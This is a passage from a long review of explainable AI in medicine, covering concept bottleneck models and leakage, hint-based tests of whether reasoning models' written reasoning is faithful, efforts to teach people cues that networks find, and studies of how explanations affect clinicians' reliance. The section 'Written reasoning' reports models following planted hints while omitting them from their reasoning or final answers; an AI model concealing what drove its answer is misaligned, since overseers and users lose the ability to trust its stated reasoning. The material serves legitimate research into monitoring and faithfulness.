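Suppose a network grades knee arthritis from 0 to 3 as 0.6 × joint narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs. If it scores narrowing at 2 and spurs at 3, it predicts 2.4. Unlike a heat map, this method lets a radiologist correct the prediction. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can change the spur score to 0, which lowers the prediction to 1.2.

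Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, using ten concepts that radiologists use. To simulate a radiologist's corrections, they replaced the network's two most useful concept scores with the recorded ones, and the typical error in the grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bottleneck also helped against one kind of shortcut, identifying a bird by its background. In a test with bird photos, each species had its own type of background during training and a different one during testing. The bottleneck model got 48% of the birds wrong, compared with 63% for an ordinary network.

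All this assumes that a concept score contains only the concept. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that it can contain more. They trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a collection with every 4 and 5 removed. The true answer to both was always no, so the concepts could not help anyone tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two scores did so with 69% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Some digits look more like a 4 than others do, and this produced small differences in the scores that carried some information about whether a digit was odd or even.

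Researchers call this *leakage*. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if its predicted score carries more information about the answer than its true value does:

I(predicted concept; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

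One example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. The network may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the model uses.

Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so ordinary testing will not reveal it. Passing on only a yes or no for each concept prevents most leakage, although Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a direct test in which researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. This makes the concepts meaningless, so any remaining accuracy must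 come from leaked information. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier design that needs no expert concept labels leaked strongly.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, one of which has almost no leakage because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Written reasoning

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. A reasoning model writes out steps before its answer, one word or part of a word at a time. Each new piece depends on the question and everything written so far, so the written steps can influence the answer. But the question also influences the answer directly, through calculations that never appear in the text.

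Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, then switches to C when they ask again and add that a professor believes the answer is C. The hint must have caused the change. If the written reasoning is a chemical argument for C that never mentions the professor, it is plausible but unfaithful.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them:

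faithfulness rate = 7,161 ÷ 10,276 = 69.7%

The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. It was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The rate for the professor hint was 53.9% when a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, and 97.3% under a procedure that first accepted any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes". DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% overall in the new study, nearly twice its earlier figure, probably in part because the hints were more explicit and the criteria looser.

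Many users see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the same models' responses for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times, and these words appeared in its reasoning in 93% of those cases but never in its answer. A keyword search is crude, but differences in wording alone can't explain so large a gap.

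*CRoS* (2026) describes a training method that made models mention more often the hints that had influenced their answers. In one example, seven models trained in different ways all switched from the right answer to a number puzzle to the wrong one suggested by a hint. A model that mentions the hint can still be wrong, but the reader then has grounds to reject its answer.

A hint test covers only influences that researchers plant. A model that always mentions the hint could still leave out whatever drives its answers on ordinary questions, where nobody knows which influences to look for.

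### Evidence that has no name

An explanation in human concepts works well for exposing a bad reason. If a model's main concept for a collapsed lung is "chest drain", a doctor can reject the prediction at once. Such an explanation is much less useful when the model may be right for a reason people don't know.

In a bottleneck without leakage, two images with the same concept scores always get the same prediction. Some of the early marks in the Norwegian cancer study were at sites where the radiologists could find nothing, even in hindsight. A bottleneck built from the features that radiologists record would have to treat those sites like healthy tissue. If the early marks reflected a real sign of cancer rather than luck, the bottleneck would have removed that sign.

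The knee study suggests how much evidence may lie outside the usual concepts. The features that radiologists record explained about three quarters of the variation in the pain predictions of Pierson's network. A bottleneck limited to those features could not have fully reproduced the remaining quarter, which may include part of why the network predicted pain better than the grade did.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should let models use some information beyond the named attributes, which is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on bird photos with only 22 named attributes, too few to identify every species. A model restricted to those attributes was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a model that could also use 500 unnamed values. With suitable training, the second model still responded properly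 when someone corrected a named attribute, and it gave most weight to nearly the same attributes as the restricted model.

The gain of 26 percentage points came from evidence that the named attributes do not describe. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with missing concepts can't fully explain a bird either. This is reasonable for everyday use, but when the model contradicts an expert, the unnamed evidence may be the source of the disagreement. A radiologist could check all 22 attributes, agree with every one, and still not know why the prediction differs.

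The other methods run into the same difficulty. A heat map can show where the evidence is, but the radiologist has already looked there and seen nothing. A language model has to use existing words, and might write "distorted tissue" because reports on cancers often contain the phrase. Showing the doctor similar past cases works somewhat better. If 10 of the 50 past mammograms that the network rates most similar were followed by cancer within four years, the doctor has evidence from past outcomes that the pattern matters, even without being able to see it. But the doctor still can't check whether this patient's image belongs with those 50. A fuller answer would be to find the missing concept inside the network and teach it to people.

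### The case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that adding explanations to black boxes is a mistake in high-stakes decisions, and that people should use models they can understand from the start. An added explanation cannot match the black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. Suppose a simple set of rules reproduces a network's predictions in 95% of cases. Nobody knows in advance in which 5% the rules will differ from the network, and those may well be the unusual cases in which the network contradicts the experts.

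Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case. It recommends that developers always aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, and says most never try. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as the scoring sheets doctors already use. Such successes are most likely when the inputs are already meaningful, like age or blood pressure. For images, how much accuracy is lost depends on the task and on the concepts.

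| Task | Error with named concepts only | Error without that restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis grade, 10 concepts (typical error on a scale of 0 to 3) | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Bird species, 112 concepts, both parts trained together | 19.9% | 17.5% |
| Bird species, 112 concepts, parts trained separately | 24.0% | 17.5% |
| Bird species, 22 concepts | 52.4% | 26.7% |

The first three rows come from Koh and colleagues. The last comes from Espinosa Zarlenga, whose less restricted model still used the 22 concepts alongside its unnamed values. Training both parts together makes the bottleneck more accurate, but it also gives the network more opportunity to leak information, so the model with 19.9% error may not be using only the concepts.

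Some critics reply that medicine has never required understanding, since doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows if trials have shown that they work. Cinà and colleagues answer that hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because operators have to recognize the ways complex tools can fail. They would use a transparent model wherever the loss of accuracy is acceptable, judged case by case. They also defend added-on explanations, though imperfect, as a way to find faults before a trial begins. The review for radiologists similarly describes the argument for built-in explanations as strong when performance is comparable, but calls added-on methods essential for auditing the black-box models that hospitals already use.

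Whether a model achieves "comparable performance" depends on the label used to score it. The knee bottleneck model lost no accuracy, but it was predicting a grade that radiologists assign from much the same features. Missing something radiologists don't record could not have lowered its score. Pierson's unrestricted network predicted patients' own pain better than the grade did. The grade is only one feature, and a richer interpretable model might close the gap, but that would have to be tested against patients' pain.

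## Learning to see what the model sees

When a network relies on evidence that has no name, researchers can try to find that evidence, describe it and teach people to see it. Whether they succeed depends on why people miss it. People who seem unable to perceive it may just not have been told what to look for.

People long thought that telling male day-old chicks from females took years of practice. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, who quickly did as well as professional chick sexers. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) use this example to suggest that finding such a cue may be harder than learning it.

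Other cues are invisible to people, however well someone describes them. Nobody can see how long the DNA fragments in a tube of blood are, but a laboratory can measure them and a doctor can use the result.

A pattern may also be too diffuse to describe, like the one the networks used to recognize race from almost any part of an X-ray. People may still be able to learn such a pattern. Radiologists often report a gut feeling about an image after a brief look, and some people can learn with practice to sense abnormality in mammograms that show no visible lesion, although the skill fades.

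Research teams working on chess, eyes and blood have followed roughly the same procedure:

1. Find what in the network's internal activity drives its answers.
2. State it as a hypothesis about the input, or collect examples that illustrate it.
3. Build something from it that works without the network, such as a short formula or a lesson.
4. Test the formula or the students on new data.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

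AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for ideas that grandmasters do not already use.

AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many lines of play. The researchers compared positions on a line it preferred with positions on a line it rated as worse. The network represents each position internally as a long list of numbers, z. They looked for a list of weights, v, such that

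v · z (preferred line) > v · z (worse line)

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. They also kept the weights small in total, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose the preferred position is (3, 1, 5) and the worse one is (3, 4, 2). The weights (0, 0, 1) give 5 and 2, so the third number alone separates them. Each such list of weights is a candidate concept.

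Most candidate concepts are useless, so the team applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To test whether a concept was novel, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on human games, and kept the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games.

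Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in puzzles that illustrated the surviving concepts. Next they studied similar puzzles along with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new ones. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. They learned from examples, so they could pick up a concept even if nobody could put it into words.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Each round had only a dozen or so puzzles, so a gain of 6 points is about one extra correct answer. If the lesson had taught nothing and each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance of all four improving. The players may also have improved because they had warmed up or learned to guess what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. A comparison group that studied unrelated solutions would help rule out these explanations.

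An answer in this study was counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. AlphaZero's move is a reasonable reference when AlphaZero plays much better than people, but it can still be wrong. Playing out the disputed positions many times would provide a more independent check.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify these concepts with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from its deeper layers. The deeper layers may use ideas that people have no name for, or they may store the familiar ones in a form that the researchers' method could not read.

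### Telling men's eyes from women's

Ophthalmologists photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease, but they can't tell from the photograph whether the patient is a man or a woman. In 2018 a team led by Ryan Poplin reported a network that could, with an AUROC of 0.97. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes another. That network's AUROC was 0.93, and its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from outside the original collection, according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. Some of its success therefore depended on the original collection, but most of it carried over to the outside photographs.

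A patient's sex has little diagnostic value, but it is a good test case because the records already contain it. Delavari and colleagues trained their own network on 3,306 photographs, using only healthy eyes so that the network could not rely on differences in how often men and women get eye diseases. They then made heat maps and used a program to alter photographs to maximize the network's "male" or "female" response. The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels, and the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, became more prominent.

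The heat maps came from the combination of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation that failed Adebayo's randomization test, so they were poor evidence of what the network had learned. But Delavari and colleagues used the pictures only as inspiration. From them they wrote down 14 measurable hypotheses, such as "the area around the optic disc is darker in men". On 100 new photographs, nine of the 14 held up. The researchers tested those nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and five held up again. Men's retinas had

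- a greater total length of blood vessels,
- more branches in the vessel network,
- more junctions in that network,
- more of the upper outer quarter of the retina covered by vessels, and
- a darker ring around the optic disc.

The differences are small. Men's photographs had 349 junctions on average and women's had 333, but the counts varied so much that a random man's retina would have more than a random woman's only about 58% of the time. Two of the five differences barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 400 photographs came from only 297 people, and two eyes of one person are not independent evidence.

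The team then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and picked the man's. Both groups were right about 52% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, both were right 66% of the time. The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage before or after training, much as with the chicks.

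The training included both a description of the differences and 50 practice pairs with the right answer shown, so we can't tell how much each part helped. The practice alone may have taught people something not in the description, as the AlphaZero puzzles may have done. Training one group only on the description and another only on the practice pairs would separate their effects.

Another limitation is that the study shows the five features differ between men and women, but not that the network uses them. Delavari and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier study that measured about 40 features chosen from clinical knowledge.

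In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues tested the link more directly. They trained an image generator using a network's predictions, so it learned to draw the attributes the network responds to. The generator can redraw a photograph with one attribute increased or decreased, letting the researchers see how the prediction changes. They showed the attributes with the largest effects to a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists, who proposed what each one might be.

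The method revealed previously unknown differences between men's and women's retinas. It also showed that eye makeup influenced a network that predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the outside of the eye. Makeup is a shortcut here, because women may be more likely both to wear it and to be anaemic. Yet anyone can see makeup once it is pointed out, and a student could learn to predict anaemia from it, so teaching a cue successfully does not show that the disease causes it.

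### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, an AI company that works on brain diseases, built a model called Pleiades to analyse this DNA. Pleiades reads the DNA sequence together with methylation, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. The company trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from Pleiades' internal values, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

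In January 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which reported what drove Pleiades' predictions. The researchers first found that they could read both methylation and fragment length from the model's internal values. But a network can contain information without using it, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the internal values as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis.

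Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's disease. Cancer researchers already study fragment length, but nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's.

To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven statistics about fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of DNA. That gave 2,478 measurements for only 81 people, enough that many could match the diagnoses by chance. So the researchers drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept only the 11 measurements that were selected in at least 90 of them. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, made the final prediction.

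They tested this formula on 25 people from a separate group, which differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed its members.

| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

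Fragment length probably does better than guessing, since its interval lies above 0.5. But the intervals overlap so much that data from 25 people can't establish that it works better than methylation. The final classifier scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier detects something specific to Alzheimer's, though a classifier that failed to work on new data would score the same.

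Fragment length may also be a shortcut. How a clinic stores or processes blood can affect the DNA in it, and patients' samples may have been handled differently from healthy volunteers'. The researchers reduced this risk by ranking the measurements within each person instead of using their absolute values. They acknowledge that the signal could still come from a confounder, and that only laboratory experiments can establish a biological cause.

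Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Prima Mente is Goodfire's customer, and Goodfire uses the finding to advertise its services in *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports more impressive figures from Prima Mente, with an 89% success rate for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97% with protein markers added. These figures describe Pleiades, not the fragment-length formula, so they can't confirm Goodfire's finding. Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way. A replication by researchers with no stake in either company, on blood collected under one protocol, would be much stronger evidence than the data from the 25 people.

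### How much of the model's performance people recover

A simple version may capture only part of what the original model uses. Because an AUROC of 0.5 is guessing, one rough measure is

share recovered = (simple version's AUROC − 0.5) ÷ (original model's AUROC − 0.5)

The trained people's scores fit this formula, because picking the man's eye from a random pair is the same task that the AUROC describes.

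| Simple version | Its AUROC | Original model | Its AUROC | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trained on retinal photographs | 0.66 | Delavari's network | 0.73 | 70% |
| People trained on retinal photographs | 0.66 | Poplin's network | 0.97 | 34% |
| Formula using hand-measured retinal features | 0.78 | Poplin's network | 0.97 | 60% |
| Formula using fragment length | 0.78 | Pleiades | About 0.82 | 88% |

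The figure for the hand-measured features comes from *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school*, and the one for Pleiades comes from Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146*. The comparisons are rough, because the simple version and the original were often tested on different people. On a second set of photographs, Delavari's network scored only 0.66, so the trained people matched it. For fragment length, the confidence interval alone runs from about a fifth of Pleiades' performance to above it.

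Poplin's team had about 540 times as many photographs as Delavari's, so Delavari's network probably never learned much of what Poplin's did, and the lesson could not include what it had missed. In Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*, Ipek Oruc, who led the study, says the gap between 66% and perfect accuracy means that more differences remain to be found. She may be right, but the rest of the signal could also be spread over hundreds of tiny differences, too many to hold in mind at once.

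Even if the simple version recovers a high share of the original model's performance, that doesn't settle a particular disagreement, because two models can have the same AUROC and be right about different patients. Suppose the original contradicts doctors on 100 patients and is right about 60 of them. If the simple version is right about only 10 of those 60, its cue doesn't explain most of the cases where the original was right and the doctors were wrong. Researchers should therefore also report how the simple version does on the disputed cases.

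### What a success or a failure shows

Suppose a model flags a spot on a mammogram, but a radiologist clears the mammogram because the spot looks normal. If researchers can describe the cue the model used, measure it without the model and show that it predicts cancer in new patients, the radiologist can no longer object that nothing is there. The result supports the model's disagreement when the cue is present, and the strength of that support depends on how much more common the cue is in women who later develop cancer than in other women.

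A convincing explanation of why the cue works is weaker evidence than the new data. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of arguments about explanation in medicine, describes the case of radical mastectomy. Surgeons long preferred it on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

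Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have been relying on noise, but the researchers may also have extracted the wrong feature, described it badly or tested too few people. In the retinal study, a real difference as small as the one later confirmed in the dark ring would pass the first test, on 100 photographs, only about a third of the time, so some of the nine hypotheses that the team discarded may be true. The cue may also vary between groups of patients. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), heat maps for diabetic eyes highlighted the central retina in women but the optic disc and outer vessels in men. A lesson based on healthy eyes might therefore not work for diabetic ones.

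Running the original model on the same new data narrows the explanation. If the model fails too, it probably learned a quirk of its training data. If it succeeds where the formula fails, the evidence exists but the researchers' formula doesn't capture it. And if the formula succeeds but trained people fail, the cue is real but is better measured with an instrument than by eye.

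## Whether explanations help people spot a wrong model

Few doctors will be taught which cues a network relies on before they use it. Usually they will see a prediction, perhaps with a heat map or a written explanation, and have to decide whether to accept it. The usual argument for showing explanations is that a bad one will expose a wrong prediction. Researchers test this by showing people the answers of a model that is sometimes wrong, with and without explanations, and counting how often they follow it.

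### What counts as help

An explanation helps if people follow the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this *appropriate reliance*. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *Automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, leads to over-reliance.

A rise in accuracy is not enough to show that an explanation helps, because persuasion alone can produce one. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and people follow it 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong. They get 48 + 8 = 56 questions right. If a persuasive explanation makes them follow it 80% of the time, they get 64 + 4 = 68 right. Their accuracy has risen by 12 points, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad. A better measure is

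discrimination = share of right answers followed − share of wrong answers followed

which is zero in both cases.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from a model that was right 75% of the time. When the advice became more detailed and included written explanations, the share of decisions in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Nearly all of that increase would be expected if people had just agreed with the model more often, whether or not it was right.

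### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested four ways of presenting a prediction. Orson Xu, who led the study, is not the Xu whose bounds on human accuracy were described earlier. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on 10 of the 12. Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw a heat map, three similar photographs with the same label as the prediction, or a paragraph of text.

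GPT-4V, a language model, wrote the text after the researchers gave it a separate classifier's prediction and asked it to explain that prediction. The text therefore supported the prediction even when the prediction was wrong, and could not show why the classifier had made it.

With the model's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, still below the model's 83.3%. The change depended on whether the model was right.

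| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who misjudged a photograph when the model was wrong had given the model's answer. Compared with showing only the prediction, adding a text explanation raised agreement with the model by about 5 points when it was right and 6.5 when it was wrong, so it persuaded people without helping them spot errors. The extra loss of accuracy from wrong advice was statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy between the four groups were not.

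Text still raised people's accuracy the most on average, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for a bare prediction, because the model was usually right. If the model had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, text would have lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points and a bare prediction by 3.0.

In one case, the model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and a lay person told to look for it can easily find some in an irregular mole. Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely invented signs but often cited ones that were unclear or only partly present. They suggest that text persuades because it offers a complete story, while people have to interpret a heat map or compare similar photographs themselves. People also trusted text more than the other explanations even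 when dermatologists had rated it poor. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

### Doctors with the same kinds of explanation

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images, and the model was right about 79% of the time. Without the model, the physicians' first answer was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing its prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing the prediction with a text explanation raised it by 17.7. Zewe reports that physicians did best without an explanation, but DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The text may therefore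 not have made physicians less accurate than the prediction alone did.

Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the experiment is a weaker test of it than it seems. The physicians were right 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much, and switching from one wrong diagnosis to the model's wrong diagnosis would not change it.

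The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them than among the physicians. Participants counted as deferential if they were right only on images where the model was right. But a student who rejected the model's wrong answer and chose another wrong one would also count, so the measure mixes deference with lack of skill. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate to begin with (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would be wrong on both of the images the model got wrong a quarter of the time.

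Text did improve the match between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without the model. This could be useful even if the diagnoses are no better, because a doctor who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can ask a colleague.

### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) found that text explanations could mislead people with medical training too. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with only the model's prediction, 20 with a heat map added, 20 with a text explanation added, and 20 with both. The model suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants believed they were using four different models, but the same model made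 all the predictions.

Overall, people were about equally accurate with all four kinds of advice. When the model was wrong, however, they were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate with text than with both. Yet they liked text best and ranked heat maps last, and they thought the model was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text. A hospital that chose the explanations its doctors preferred would have picked text, the kind that misled them most.

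Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Heat maps, with or without text, helped when right predictions came with good explanations and wrong predictions came with poor ones. In one case, the model wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed, and the poor explanations helped doctors notice the error. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and explanations that the radiologists had rated highly for accuracy led doctors to agree with the wrong diagnosis.

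### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Another study found a clear benefit from written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. Each of the other groups saw GPT-4's answers in a different format, either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

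The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. But it didn't make them better at rejecting bad advice. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the brief version 30.6%. Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it answered briefly. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was no longer significant when the researchers compared only cases on which all three versions were equally right or wrong, though that also removed many of the cases where the format could matter.

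The list did much worse. Radiologists chose its first diagnosis 80% of the time when both that diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. A shorter list may be safer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two most likely answers to difficult questions raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and did not lower it when the model was wrong.

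These results conflict with the chest X-ray study, where text increased over-reliance. Expertise may explain the difference, since the radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and the chest X-ray participants were not specialists. The comparison also differed, because the radiologist experiment compared long text with short text rather than with no text. Its "brief" answers averaged 63 words. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases, too few to show how radiologists would respond to its errors in general.

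### Heat maps that point to the wrong place

In the chest X-ray study, poor heat maps helped people notice errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a larger trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues that used deliberately biased models, found no such benefit. In this trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who were struggling to breathe. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine case descriptions, and the researchers randomly assigned 226 to see explanations and 231 to see none.

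University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them, while biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Even so, the heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

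Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Someone who sees bones highlighted on a heat map may not realize that the model is responding to age. They may also reasonably assume that the map is imprecise, since heat maps often miss the lesion. In the chest X-ray study, participants had to rate how useful each explanation was for deciding whether the model was right. The rating was meant to make them engage with the explanation, and may have made them more critical than clinicians usually are.

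### The cost of checking and differences between people

Checking an answer takes much more effort than accepting it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. In another experiment it describes, explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while links to sources helped people accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones. A link gives people something to check besides the model's own argument. With chest X-rays, participants took 43 seconds per image when the prediction came with a text explanation and 36 when it didn't, but they may have spent the extra time reading the explanation rather than testing it.

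People may also judge an explanation by the wrong features. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that the features that made people trust explanations differed from those that predicted right answers. Teams relied on the AI too little more often than too much, but when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, more than 10% of teams that had started with the right answer abandoned it.

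Average results can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images alone, 65 with a model's estimates, and 65 with both estimates and explanations. The model was a prototype network, so its explanations showed similar parts of earlier images. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates and to 14.3 when explanations were added, but the second improvement was not statistically significant.

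Some clinicians got worse with explanations. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images without explanations to 98% with them, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Neither experience nor age predicted who would benefit. Those who said the explanations helped them tended to improve, but with ten people this is weak evidence. The explanations always came last, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

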